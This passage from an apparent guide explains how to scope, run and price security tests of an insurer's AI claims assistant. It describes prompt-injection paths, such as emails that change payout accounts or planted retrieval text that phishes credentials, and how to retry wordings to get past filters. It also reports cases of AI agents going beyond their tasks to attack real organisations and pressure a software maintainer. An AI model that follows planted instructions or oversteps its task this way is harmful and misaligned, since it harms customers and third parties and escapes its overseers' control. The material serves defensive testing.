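| Output filter | A program removes images from unknown servers, or a model looks for confidential text | By fixed rule or by probability |
| Tool permission | The account system rejects requests about other customers | By fixed rule |
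| Human approval | A claims handler confirms each new payout account | A fixed rule holds the request, then a person decides |

Testers can usually check a case under a fixed rule with two requests, one that the rule should block and one that it should allow, as with permission checks on the server. Testing probabilistic guardrails takes repeated and varied attempts.

Fixed rules cover only the cases that the people who wrote them thought of. A filter that blocks every eight-digit number will always block an account number written in digits, but it will let the same number through when it is spelled out in words. Testers learn more by looking for cases the rule misses than by repeating cases it covers.

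Human approval is easy to misclassify, because some developers enforce it in ordinary software and others only instruct the model to ask first. If software holds a payment until a handler presses a button, the model can't skip that step, although the handler may still approve a fraud. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of an instruction to ask first in realistic workplace software, on tasks with ambiguous wording and complicated permissions. The instruction cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and the newer GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. Approval enforced by software would have held all of those transactions for a person to check.

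Other guardrails may act too late. OpenAI monitors Astra for signs that it has gone beyond a user's instructions, and can pause the conversation. But the monitor runs while the agent works, and OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. Testers of version C should check whether the bank account changed, even if the monitor raised an alarm. They should also use the same programming interface as the live system, because OpenAI doesn't apply this monitor to every interface.

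### Why a filter makes the test longer

Suppose the bare model follows an attack email 20% of the time. Under the detection formula, a tester needs 14 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. The insurer then adds an input filter that misses 5% of attacks. If the filter's failures are independent of the model's, the complete attack succeeds 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of the time, and the tester needs 299 attempts. A second, equally good filter would lower the rate to 0.05% and raise the attempts needed to 5,990.

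The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. An email that reads like ordinary business correspondence might be more likely both to get past the filter and to persuade the model. In the worst case, the model follows every email that the filter misses. The complete attack then succeeds 5% of the time, and 59 attempts are enough to find it. The test is shorter because the protection is five times weaker than the insurer calculated. If the model instead mostly follows blatant commands, which the filter recognises, the true rate is below 1%.

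Shared failures can occur when a filter runs on a weaker model than the one it protects. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), a more capable model may be easier to attack if the model monitoring it can't understand the conversation. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biological misuse separately from its classifiers (models that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless), so that the two are less likely to fail together.

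Testers can measure the dependence by saving the attacks that work with the filter off and then passing them through the filter. Suppose 600 attempts produce 120 successes and the filter stops all 120. By the 3/n rule, the filter misses less than about 2.5% of attacks that work on the model, so an attempt gets past both the model and the filter less than about 0.5% of the time. A run of 600 clean attempts with the filter on would give the same bound, but the first method also gives the insurer 120 saved attacks to rerun whenever it adjusts the filter.

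The figure of 299 also applies only if every attempt has a new chance of passing the filter. Many filters give identical text an identical score, so resending a blocked email 298 times is pointless. A tester who can run the filter separately might instead try 59 different wordings, which gives a 95% chance that at least one gets through. Fourteen complete attempts with the wording that got through then give about the same chance of getting the model to follow the attack at least once, if it still does so 20% of the time. The chance of succeeding at both steps is about 91%, with 73 attempts instead of 299.

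Adding a filter doesn't always multiply the protection. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade, in which lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more compute. An attack gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage misses 5% of the attacks that reach it, the cascade misses 9.75% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05). Two filters with the same miss rate that each check all traffic, and can each block an exchange, would miss 0.25% if they failed independently. Developers accept the higher miss rate because a cascade needs much less compute, and they can reduce the first stage's misses by setting it to flag more exchanges. A tester told that a system has "two-stage filtering" should ask which design it uses before estimating the number of attempts.

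### Testing with guardrails on, off or one at a time

Testers working with every guardrail on face the same defenses as an outside attacker, and only this kind of test directly measures how often a real attack would succeed. The measurement requires repeated attempts. OpenAI reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 attacks, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra with safeguards enabled, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt fails, though, the testers can't tell which guardrail stopped them. The insurer might later relax the input filter because customers complain, without knowing that nothing else was stopping the attack.

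With the guardrails off, testers can see what protection would remain if the guardrails failed. In version C, they could find out whether an email that gets past both filters can change a payout account. They need far fewer attempts to find an attack that works, but their success rate doesn't describe what outsiders could achieve.

AISI tests models with guardrails off to learn the most they can do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block help with hacking, and had given the agents internet access. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the task and took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put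 malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The runs show that the behaviour was possible, but 10 in 122 isn't an estimate of how often the public would encounter it, because the public can't use the models in that configuration. Runs with the classifiers off also don't show whether the classifiers would have stopped the agents.

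The incident also shows why this kind of test needs strong containment. AISI noticed it when general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine, and it is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run. In September 2026, AISI reported on unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations, where no real project was at risk. For version C, the testers should have a copy that can't send email or reach the bank before anyone turns the filters off.

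Testing guardrails separately and together shows how much each one reduces successful attacks. Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time with both filters off, 1% with only the input filter on, 18% with only the output filter on and 0.9% with both on. The output filter adds little on this attack path, so the insurer shouldn't count on it if the input filter fails. It may still be useful elsewhere, for example against a customer who asks for someone else's records. Two filters have four on/off combinations, but six guardrails have 64, so testers usually have to choose a few.

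OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists three layers of guardrails: trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and offline detection and disruption of abuse. When OpenAI tested the refusals alone against a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to break its rules), Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.0%. These figures don't measure how many of the remaining attacks the other layers would stop. OpenAI also gave four outside testing organisations an interface that showed which stage had blocked an attempt, so they could work on one layer at a time. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

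For version C, testers could first look for attacks with the filters off, then run the successful ones through each filter, and finally try complete attacks with everything on. The last step is necessary because the parts may interact. For instance, if a filter removes one suspicious sentence from an email and passes on the rest, the model receives text that the testers haven't tried in the earlier steps.

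### What strong guardrails cost to test

Published times for breaking the guardrails of the best-defended models range from minutes to thousands of hours. Most are for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests to the same model. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. On the older one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that drew out answers about biological misuse. The newer one took over seven hours and required a new attack. More recently, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

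Anthropic's figures are much higher. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attacks by people looking for a universal jailbreak. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming against the version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, no attack got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

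| Target | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Older of two leading systems (AISI) | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| Newer of the two (AISI) | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI's newest chatbot in May 2026 (The Star) | About 6 hours | Hacking tips |
| First classifier prototype (Anthropic) | Over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Over 1,700 hours | No attack answered all eight questions in full |

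AISI's figures are the time one expert team took to succeed, while Anthropic's are the total time spent by people who didn't meet the target. Anthropic's result also doesn't rule out attacks that answered some of the eight questions. If successes came at a steady hourly rate, seeing none in 1,700 hours would put that rate below about one per 570 hours (3/1,700 per hour). An insurer who bought ten tester-days from similarly skilled testers would then have at most a 13% chance of seeing a guardrail like that fail.

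The insurer has little reason to buy that test. A classifier trained to spot questions about weapons isn't designed to catch an email that changes a payout account. AISI found that protection was uneven even within a single model, with jailbreaks often much easier to find outside biological misuse. A thief also needs only one attack that works on version C, not a universal one. The insurer's own filters will probably fail much sooner than Anthropic's did, and an hour of testing them is more likely to reveal something the insurer can fix.

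Guardrails that stopped a fixed set of attacks have often failed against testers who could adapt their attacks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that worked against the best-defended systems. OpenAI tested Astra and its safeguards both ways. Tests with known jailbreaks showed no material decline from earlier results, but searches for new ones found some that produced help with exploiting software flaws. OpenAI then added countermeasures. One measured part of its automated testing took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, counting only the model under attack.

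Automation of this kind weakens usd's claim that automated tools can do the groundwork but can't yet match the creative work of experts. However, OpenAI's automated attackers had advantages that an ordinary vendor's tool lacks, including access to the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. A buyer shouldn't assume that a similarly described tool performs as well.

A fixed set of attacks is still a cheap way to check after an update whether an old weakness has returned, but a buyer may pay for original testing and get only a fixed set. Help Net Security reports that OWASP's buying guide warns against vendors who pass off stock jailbreak libraries as original work. The guide also recommends guardrail bypass rate as a measure. A buyer can interpret that rate only if the vendor states which guardrails were on and whether the testers changed their attacks after one failed.

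### Blocked accounts, rate limits and refused customers

Testing a guardrail can trigger the model provider's own safeguards. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds and may restrict, suspend or ban them. If testers send hundreds of hostile prompts through the insurer's normal account, they could interrupt the service for real customers. Business customers can attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one user instead of the whole account. The insurer should use a separate account for the test and ask its model provider which attacks are allowed.

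OpenAI may also move a suspicious account to stricter settings. The testers' 200th attempt could then face stronger guardrails than their first, and the success rate would combine results from both settings. A real attacker with a new account would face the weaker guardrails. Testers should record when refusals become more frequent and repeat some early attacks from a new account to see whether they still work.

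Rate limits lengthen a test too. If version C accepts 20 messages an hour from each account, 299 attempts from one account take about 15 hours. Testers can first confirm that the limit works, including when someone opens several accounts, and then ask the insurer to lift it for the test accounts.

Testers also have to send legitimate requests, as they do for permission checks. Anthropic's first prototype resisted attacks but refused too many harmless questions. An updated version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and the 2026 system refused 0.05% of real traffic. At 100,000 messages a year, that would mean 380 additional refusals for the updated version and 50 total refusals for the 2026 system, some of them justified.

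Stronger safeguards can also block more harmless requests. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. OpenAI acknowledges the same problem with GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, and says some of Luna's better jailbreak scores may come from a general tendency to refuse.

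For the insurer, the most useful legitimate requests to test are those that resemble attacks. A customer might write, "Please ignore my last email and use the new account number below." A filter trained to spot prompt injection could easily block that message. To show that the filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.5% of legitimate messages, the insurer needs to test about 600 with none blocked. It can run old customer emails through the filter in-house, so the testers never receive them, and add difficult examples like the one above. It should report results for the difficult examples separately, since such messages are rare in normal use.

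### How far an insurer can rely on guardrails

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) says its countermeasures against evasion attacks on LLMs "can make attacks more difficult or reduce potential damage" (Paganini, 2025, *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*). Paganini adds that they demand more resources from attackers but don't guarantee immunity. SRLabs is more skeptical of guardrails, calling prompt injection "an architecture problem, not something a guardrail fixes".

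The filter that cuts the success rate from 20% to 1% raises the number of tries an attacker needs for an even chance of success from three or four to 69. How much this matters depends on how easily the attacker can retry. A dishonest customer with a script could send 69 messages in minutes if nothing limited the rate. A stranger who has to wait for a handler's question to bring up the right email could need months to make 69 tries, and somebody would probably notice.

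SRLabs supports its view with the case of an organisation that left a debugging mode on in a public AI assistant. From there, SRLabs found a path to administrator credentials and then to the identity tokens the assistant held, without touching the model. A filter on the model's input or output wouldn't have been on that path. SRLabs stresses that this is only one case, and it sells tests that begin with configuration and permissions, but the point about filters doesn't depend on how common such mistakes are.

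The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because BSI's measures include sandboxing and explicit user confirmation, which change what the system can do. SRLabs has the better argument wherever the insurer can write a fixed rule against a serious harm. But changing the architecture can't stop a hostile email from distorting the summary a claims handler reads, because the assistant has to summarise emails. For that risk, the insurer has to rely mainly on filters and model training, which need repeated testing.

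The insurer could require a phone call to the customer before any change to a payout account takes effect. The testers would check that the tool won't change the account without a record of the call, and that the model can't create that record. They could then move most of the 299 attempts from the payout path to emails meant to mislead the handler.

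## Access given to testers and parts left out

To check that the payout tool rejects any change made without a recorded phone call, testers need to know about the rule and be able to send requests directly to the tool. The chat window alone gives them neither, and the insurer can't make up for the missing access by buying more tester-days.

Security firms usually distinguish three levels of access. For version C they would mean roughly this:

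- In black-box testing, testers get the chat window and anything else an outsider could reach.
- In grey-box testing, they also get accounts, the system prompts, the list of tools and an architecture diagram.
- In white-box testing, they also get source code, logs, configuration and sometimes the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

Other papers define grey-box and white-box access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers post-incident investigations, counts logs and retrieval stores as grey-box access and reserves "white-box" for someone who holds the weights and training data. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use "grey-box" for limited access to a model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible words. They put code and documents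 in a separate category, "outside-the-box". By either definition, an insurer that rents its model could never order a white-box test. The scope should therefore list what testers will receive rather than rely on a label.

### What testers gain from more access

usd AG considers a purely black-box approach "particularly inefficient" because models behave randomly. Its testers go through the architecture with the client and derive attack paths from it.

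Suppose testers with only a chat window guess that version C might have 25 tools, when it has ten. If a request fails, they can't tell whether the tool doesn't exist or the model declined to use it that time. At 149 attempts per tool, they could make 2,235 attempts to use 15 tools that don't exist. The insurer could prevent this by sending them a list of the tools.

Logs save time in a similar way. When a planted email has no effect, testers can use the logs to see which step stopped it and work out what to change in the next attempt.

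Testers who see only the model's answers will miss some weaknesses. For example, a tampered tool can return correct results while it reads files or forwards data elsewhere, so SRLabs compares what the model is told about a tool with what the tool does.

Black-box testing shows what an outsider can achieve unaided. A tester who starts with the system prompts can't say how long a stranger would need to work them out. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, say that evidence from black-box tests definitely concerns the system itself, whereas other evidence is less conclusive. An architecture diagram, for example, may show an approval step that a later release removed. Testers can also rerun the same black-box test after the internals change. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for an audit and accept that it often needs supplementing.

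A buyer can have both kinds of test if the unaided one comes first, because testers can't forget a diagram once they have seen it. SRLabs works first as an ordinary user, then with the prompts and tool connections, and finally with the architecture and code.

### The evidence on access

Most research on access concerns audits of models, not tests of applications. Casper and colleagues argue that a limited number of queries can prove a failure exists but can't rule out others. With the weights, auditors can calculate how to change an input to make a failure more likely. People developed several of the most effective attacks on two older closed models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, by working them out on an open model first. Casper and colleagues also argue that code, documents and the developer's own test results help auditors choose better tests.

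Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, expect that more access will reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. They treat information and time as separate from access to the model, since an auditor can have plenty of one and little of another. For example, two outside organisations had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

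Both papers review earlier work. Neither compares the number of findings from two teams given different access to the same application. They support usd AG's general argument, but an insurer can't use them to calculate how many tester-days a diagram would save.

For the insurer, documents are probably more useful to testers than model weights, because the tools and permissions decide what a successful attack can do. The insurer may also be unable to supply the weights. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even outside auditors of the leading developers' systems depend on the developer's discretion and often get only black-box access. If the model is open, however, anyone can download its weights and prepare attacks in private, so the testers should be able to do the same.

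More access can also expose secrets and take up the company's staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically, a record of the files testers open, and one person at the company who coordinates the work. The insurer can share a diagram at little risk, but its live logs contain customers' conversations. Logs from a copy of the system filled with invented customers would be nearly as useful to the testers.

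### What common exclusions hide

Buyers leave parts out of a test because another company runs them, testing might damage them, or money is short. Most of the exclusions below are also on devansh's list of scoping mistakes.

| Left out | Usual reason | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's model | The provider secures it | Unsafe use of the model's output, or attacks that run up the bill |
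| Document ingestion | Documents look like content, not software | Planted text that changes answers |
| Conversations of several turns | Single messages are easier to automate | Refusals that weaken over a conversation |
| Live tools | A test could change real data | Actions the tool should have rejected |
| Web and cloud components | Another test supposedly covers them | Exposed administration pages, passwords and tokens |

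*From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch, 2025) gives an example of what testers miss when they can't add text to an assistant's retrieval store. An attacker plants an instruction there to ask anyone with a payroll question to log in again. An employee asks where to find payroll information, types an email address and password into the chat, and gets a link that passes both to the attacker's site. The assistant answers payroll questions normally until someone plants that instruction, so testers who may only ask questions would see nothing wrong.

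Replacing tools with imitations has a similar effect. Lynch also describes a weakness in PandasAI, a data analysis program that runs model-written Python code on the host machine. Testers with only an imitation that replied "done" could see that the model wrote hostile code, but not whether the machine would run it or what the code could reach.

A test of single messages leaves out attacks that build up over several turns, and it can't show whether text from one conversation affects the next.

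Excluding ordinary web and cloud faults may be the most damaging omission. SRLabs reports that the easiest way into the AI systems it has tested has been an ordinary fault. Rehme, Piontek and Marx describe the case behind SRLabs' warning about debugging modes in *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*. They found the address of an assistant's backend in code that its public web page sent to every browser. One malformed request, made without logging in, produced an error page containing the administrator's username and password, a list of internal routes and the full system prompt.

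With that password, they could read every conversation and change the settings of the AI agents. The administration pages also displayed working login tokens for Microsoft's identity service. One token gave access to profile data in a directory with millions of employee accounts.

The case also weakens the argument that testers shouldn't see the system prompt because real attackers don't. An outsider could get the prompt with one request here. Checking for an open debugging page takes minutes, so it is worth doing even if such faults are rare.

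An insurer can reasonably leave these faults to a separate web or cloud test. The scope should then name that test, give its date and confirm that it covered the assistant's backend. Otherwise each team may assume the other has checked it. OWASP AI Exchange recommends agreeing in advance which layers testers will cover, how deeply and with how many attacks. Doing so makes such a gap visible.

### Whether to leave out the provider's model

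Advice to leave an established provider's model out of scope is partly right. Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024) explains that providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are responsible for securing their own interfaces and networks. The insurer couldn't repair a flaw in the provider's servers, and its testers would need the provider's permission to attack them. But customers still have to protect their access keys, handle the model's output safely and monitor use.

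But a tester could read "the model is out of scope" as ruling out every attempt to mislead the model. That would exclude the stranger's email from the test. The insurer can't retrain the model, but it can defend against such emails by removing a tool, restricting a parameter or requiring a phone call. devansh warns that companies using a provider's model may still put personal data in prompts or act on answers without checking them.

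A clearer exclusion would cover the provider's servers, training process and weights, but not how the model behaves with version C's prompts, documents and tools. The testers can leave general questions about weapons or other forbidden subjects to the provider, unless a bad answer would cause the insurer particular harm.

The exclusion also shouldn't cover attacks that run up the bill. SRLabs tests whether an attacker can exhaust a system's allowance or send an agent into an endless loop. If a customer's message makes version C's agents call the model 500 times instead of five, the provider will normally charge for all 500 calls. Testers need a spending limit for this because the test itself could run up a large bill.

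The scope grows if the insurer trains or hosts a model itself. If it fine-tunes a model (trains an existing one further) on old claims, testers should try to extract claimants' details from it. Schellman recommends examining the training data and possible leaks as well as targeted attacks. If the insurer hosts the model, testers also need to check who can reach it, because no provider is doing that for the insurer.

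### Testing a copy or the live system

Tools that change data should be tested in staging, a copy of the system, rather than in production, the live system, because repeated attacks eventually succeed. If an attack on the payout tool works 2% of the time, 149 attempts in production would change about three real records. Testers could target invented customers, but in version C the model fills in the customer number and might choose the wrong one. During a test in production, a claims handler's ordinary question could also retrieve one of the planted emails.

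A copy of a system may have different settings from the live one. Rehme and colleagues found a debugging page on a production server. On a copy, testers might have missed the fault because debugging was switched off, or seen debugging switched on and assumed that the live system was different.

The insurer can split the testing between the live system and the copy. Testers try to change records only in the copy. On the live system, they run a few harmless checks, such as whether administration pages are open to the internet and whether permissions, prompts, model version and filter settings match those in the copy. The scope document that devansh recommends allows this split because it names the environments and login credentials for each component.

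The copy also has to be contained, so that nothing in it can reach real customers, the bank or the internet. This is harder when the copy shares a login or mail server with the live system. SRLabs notes that a sandbox (an isolated test environment) with no internet access may still reach an internal store of software packages that is connected to the internet.

A boundary that exists only in writing can fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models had to break into simulated networks. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, models broke into systems belonging to three real organisations. One fictional target shared its name with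 a real company's web domain. When a model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

The earliest incidents were in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until its July review. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had also broken into another company during a test by Irregular. Gold (2026) reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Irregular attributed this to the same fault in the test environment.

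Unlike an insurer's assistant, these models were told to attack, but testing a copy of version C relies on the same kind of assumption about its network. Anthropic concluded that checking every internet route beforehand and monitoring the logs during the runs would have helped. Before testing version C, someone should try to contact a harmless outside server from every machine in the copy, send an email to an outside address, and use the copy's credentials on the live account system, and confirm that all three attempts fail.

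Under version C's scope, testers must stop if a message leaves the copy. They can do so only if something detects the message, so the insurer also needs an alarm on outgoing traffic and a person who can shut the copy down. Written limits still help. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope.

### When a system needs another test

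A test result applies to the version of the system the testers attacked, so the report should record the model version, system prompts, tools and their permissions, data sources, user roles and guardrail settings. A change to any of these can invalidate part of the result.

| Change | Example in version C | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The insurer moves to a newer version | Everything that depends on the model's behaviour |
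| Prompt | A new sentence encourages quicker help with payouts | Rules that exist only in the prompt |
| Tool | An eleventh tool cancels policies | Routes to the tool, its permission check and its effect on other tools |
| Data source | The assistant starts reading repair firms' reports | Who can write to the source, who can read it and what planted text can do |
| Role | Repair firms get accounts | The seven new role pairings for each sensitive function |
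| Guardrail | The insurer relaxes the input filter | Saved attacks on the filter, then complete attacks |

A single test before launch won't stay valid for long in the kind of organisation devansh describes, which fine-tunes its model weekly, adds plugins monthly and updates documents daily. But few organisations could pay for a full assessment after every change. Letting a new group of people write to the help pages calls for a retest, but new pages from the same writers normally don't.

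Changing the model affects more test results than any other change. SRLabs repeats its model evaluations when a client changes the model or its version. A script can quickly recheck the permissions that ordinary code enforces, but earlier success rates for prompt injection no longer apply. If the provider allows it, the insurer should pin the model version so that it can choose when to switch and test the replacement first.

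After a model change, testers can start by rerunning saved attacks, but the new model may also be vulnerable to attacks that failed on the old one and that nobody saved. So they should also try new attacks on the paths that could do the most harm, starting with the payout account.

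## From system properties to working days and price

To price a list of attack paths, someone estimates how many days the paths will take and multiplies that by a day rate. Pen Test Partners' *G-Cloud 15 Lot 3 Cloud Support* (2026), a testing firm's description of its services for British public bodies, follows this order. A technical consultant reviews the client's information and writes down the duration, the cost and the grade of consultant needed. The firm's list of penetration tests includes web applications, mobile apps and cloud systems but has no entry for AI.

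Estimating the number of days is the difficult step, and it depends heavily on the consultant's judgement. Cobalt has turned part of this estimate into a form that buyers fill in themselves.

### Cobalt's three levels

Cobalt sells AI tests at three levels. The lowest is for simple chatbots and covers only prompt injection. The middle level, "Isolated LLM", is for a model with no connection to outside data. Testers work through OWASP's list of ten common risks in language-model applications and also test the web pages and interfaces that interact directly with the model. The top level adds retrieval. According to Cobalt's *AI/LLM Pentest Methodologies*, testers try to plant instructions in documents, recover text from embeddings and retrieve documents the user isn't allowed to see.

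Buyers enter the number of user roles separately, under the web application or API that the assistant belongs to, along with the number of interactive pages or endpoints. The form has no field for agents, tools or guardrails.

Cobalt's testing includes the model's tools. Testers find every action the model can take by itself, such as querying a database or sending an email, and try to trick it into a harmful one. But a buyer would fill in the AI part of the form the same way whether the model had one tool or ten.

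Version A of the insurer's assistant fits two levels. It is a simple chatbot, which suggests the lowest level, but it also retrieves help pages, which puts it at the highest level by Cobalt's definition. Versions B and C both belong at the highest level and have the same three user roles. If their web pages are also alike, the form gives them the same size, although version C can change payout accounts and reads emails from strangers.

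Cobalt gives buyers some opportunity to correct this. In its preparation checklist, it asks how many language-model features the buyer wants tested and notes that the number of models, the architecture and the data pipeline may affect the scope. The owner of version C should include the inventory of tools and a list of who can write to each retrieval source in the answer.

Cobalt prices its penetration testing in credits. Its January 2026 documentation equates one credit with eight hours of testing, while its *Pricing* page describes a credit as the "equivalent" of eight hours, delivered by a combination of automation and people. Three credits may therefore not mean 24 hours of a person's time, and a buyer comparing them with another firm's tester-days should ask how many hours people will work. Cobalt sells credits in annual packages, shows no price per credit, and lets customers carry few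 or no unused credits into the next contract.

### OWASP's two classes of system

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* sorts systems into only two classes. Chatbots and retrieval applications are simple, while tool-calling agents, MCP architectures and workflows with several agents are advanced. Versions A and B are therefore simple and version C is advanced. This separates B from C, which Cobalt's form may not do, but it doesn't distinguish public help pages from confidential internal documents.

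The objection from usd is that a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. The point about data applies best here, because version B reads confidential documents. The point about actions is weaker, since OWASP already counts tool-calling agents as advanced. Even so, a buyer could easily choose the wrong class, because Help Net Security lists customer-facing chatbots among OWASP's simple systems. The chatbot that reset Bob's token was customer-facing but had one tool, and its owner should have classed it by that tool.

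usd prefers to start from a threat model, whatever the category. That should give a better estimate of the work, but a buyer often has to choose a firm before anyone has written the threat model. OWASP's division helps at that earlier stage, because the two classes call for different skills. For advanced systems, Help Net Security reports, vendors should be able to test memory that persists between sessions, contain destructive tool calls, and keep logs from which someone can replay an attack of several steps. Suitable measures include how often tools misfire and how often one agent contaminates another. For simple systems, the measures include the severity of leaks and, where there is retrieval, how reliably it works under attack.

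OWASP also expects people to verify serious findings and warns against scores that a vendor can't explain. usd agrees that vendors should provide traceable logs and run multi-stage scenarios. A buyer can put all of these requirements into a request for proposals. But the two classes, like the gradings from CSA, AWS and NIST, don't specify a number of days.

### What a tester-day costs

Suppliers to the UK government's G-Cloud purchasing scheme publish their rates. *G Cloud 14* (2026), an unnamed supplier's rate card, and Razorthorn's *Cybersecurity Consulting & Testing Pricing Matrix* (2025) both list AI penetration testing separately from ordinary penetration testing. Somerford Associates' *GCloud 15 Price List* (2026) gives one rate for penetration testers from the firm mnemonic, and Stratia Cyber advertises a range.

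| Supplier or price list | AI testing, per day | Other penetration testing, per day |
|---|---|---|
| *G Cloud 14* (2026) | £1,600 | £1,200 |
| Razorthorn | £1,000–1,350 | £900–1,150 |
| Somerford Associates | No separate rate | £1,480 |
| Stratia Cyber | No separate rate | £650–1,200 |

The first two suppliers charge between 11% and 33% more per day for AI testing. A comparable rate card, *G Cloud 14* (2024), did not list AI testing and priced ordinary testing at £1,000. Two price lists are too few to establish a market rate, but at these premiums the number of days will usually affect the bill more than the higher day rate for AI testing.

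All of these are asking prices. Razorthorn considers volume discounts, and Cobalt's *Innovating with AI?* offered 40% off an AI test for a limited time. Synack's *How Much Does a Pentest Cost?* gives American asking prices for 2026 of $5,000 to $30,000 for a web application test and $1,200 to $3,000 for a day of a senior tester's time. Synack compiled these figures from other pricing guides, and it sells annual subscriptions that it presents as better value than single tests. Its guide gives no figure for AI systems, and the web application range is too wide to help much in pricing a particular system.

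Two quotations with the same day rate can lead to different bills. Synack describes a $10,000 test with a $3,000 charge for each retest, so a buyer who fixes the findings in two rounds and has each round retested would pay $16,000. Cobalt includes retests in its packages. The time of day can also change the bill. Testers from mnemonic cost £185 an hour during the standard day and £370 outside it. If the insurer allows checks on its live system only at night, eight hours of testing would cost an extra £1,480.

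### Costing versions A, B and C

A simple formula links the properties of a system to the hours:

hours = fixed work + number of attack paths × hours per path

The values below are assumptions chosen to show how the estimate works, not industry averages. A buyer should replace them with the tester's own figures. The prices use day rates of £1,000 and £1,600, the lowest and highest AI rates above, and exclude any VAT.

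| Version | Fixed hours | Paths | Hours per path | Total hours | Tester-days | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 4 | 2 | 24 | 3 | £3,000–4,800 |
| B | 24 | 12 | 2 | 48 | 6 | £6,000–9,600 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 3 | 130 | 16.25 | £16,250–26,000 |

Fixed work is the work that doesn't depend on how many paths the testers attack, such as reading the documents, getting the accounts to work, looking for exposed administration pages and writing the report. For version C, the 40 hours of fixed work might be 8 to check the accounts and the containment of the copy, 8 to compare the tool list with the running system and send scripted permission requests, 12 to look for ordinary faults in the servers, and 12 to write the report.

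Version A's four paths are a hostile script in an answer, text planted on a help page, extraction of the system prompt, and messages that run up the bill. Version B has 12 paths. It keeps those four and adds the seven role pairings that the insurer's policy forbids and one path for text planted in the internal documents.

Version C keeps the 12 and adds 18 more:

- ten that lead from a stranger's email to each of the ten tools
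- four in which a dishonest customer tries the tools that change data
- three in which a user plants text for the assistant of someone with more rights
- one in which an email distorts the summary a claims handler reads

This count includes dishonest employees, so it is wider than the scope agreed for version C at the start.

Tools, sources and roles mostly change the number of paths. An eleventh tool that cancels policies would add two paths, one from the email and one from the customer, and six hours of work. Agents and guardrails mostly change the hours per path. Each path in Version C gets three hours instead of two because the tester has to follow an attack through the orchestrator, find wordings that pass the filters and restore the records afterwards. If the agents pass each other free text, three hours may not be enough.

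Version B's seven role pairings take 14 hours in this estimate, which assumes that the model decides who may read what. If the search function checks permissions in ordinary code, a tester might script all seven in two hours. The total would then fall from 48 hours to 36, which saves a day and a half. The insurer can ask its developers which case applies before it requests a quotation.

In version A, fixed work takes two thirds of the hours, so cutting one of the four paths would save only 8% of the price. In version C, fixed work takes less than a third, and the estimate depends far more on the hours per path. The total is 100 hours at two hours per path and 160 at four. A buyer who sees only the total can't tell how many hours per path the tester assumed, so the proposal should state the number of paths and the time allowed for each.

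The hours per path are an average. The ten email paths share an entry point, so the first could take a day and the last half an hour. A path may also take less time if the first attack succeeds than if every attack fails.

When a supplier sells fixed packages, the buyer has to choose from set numbers of days. *G-Cloud 15 Pricing* (2026), one supplier's price list for security risk assessments, offers 5, 10 or 20 days at £975 a day. These assessments are not AI tests, but packages of the same lengths would suit version C badly. Ten days would leave 40 hours after the fixed work, enough for 13 of the 30 paths. Twenty days would allow four hours for every path, but the insurer would pay for almost four more days than it planned.

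### Spending half the budget

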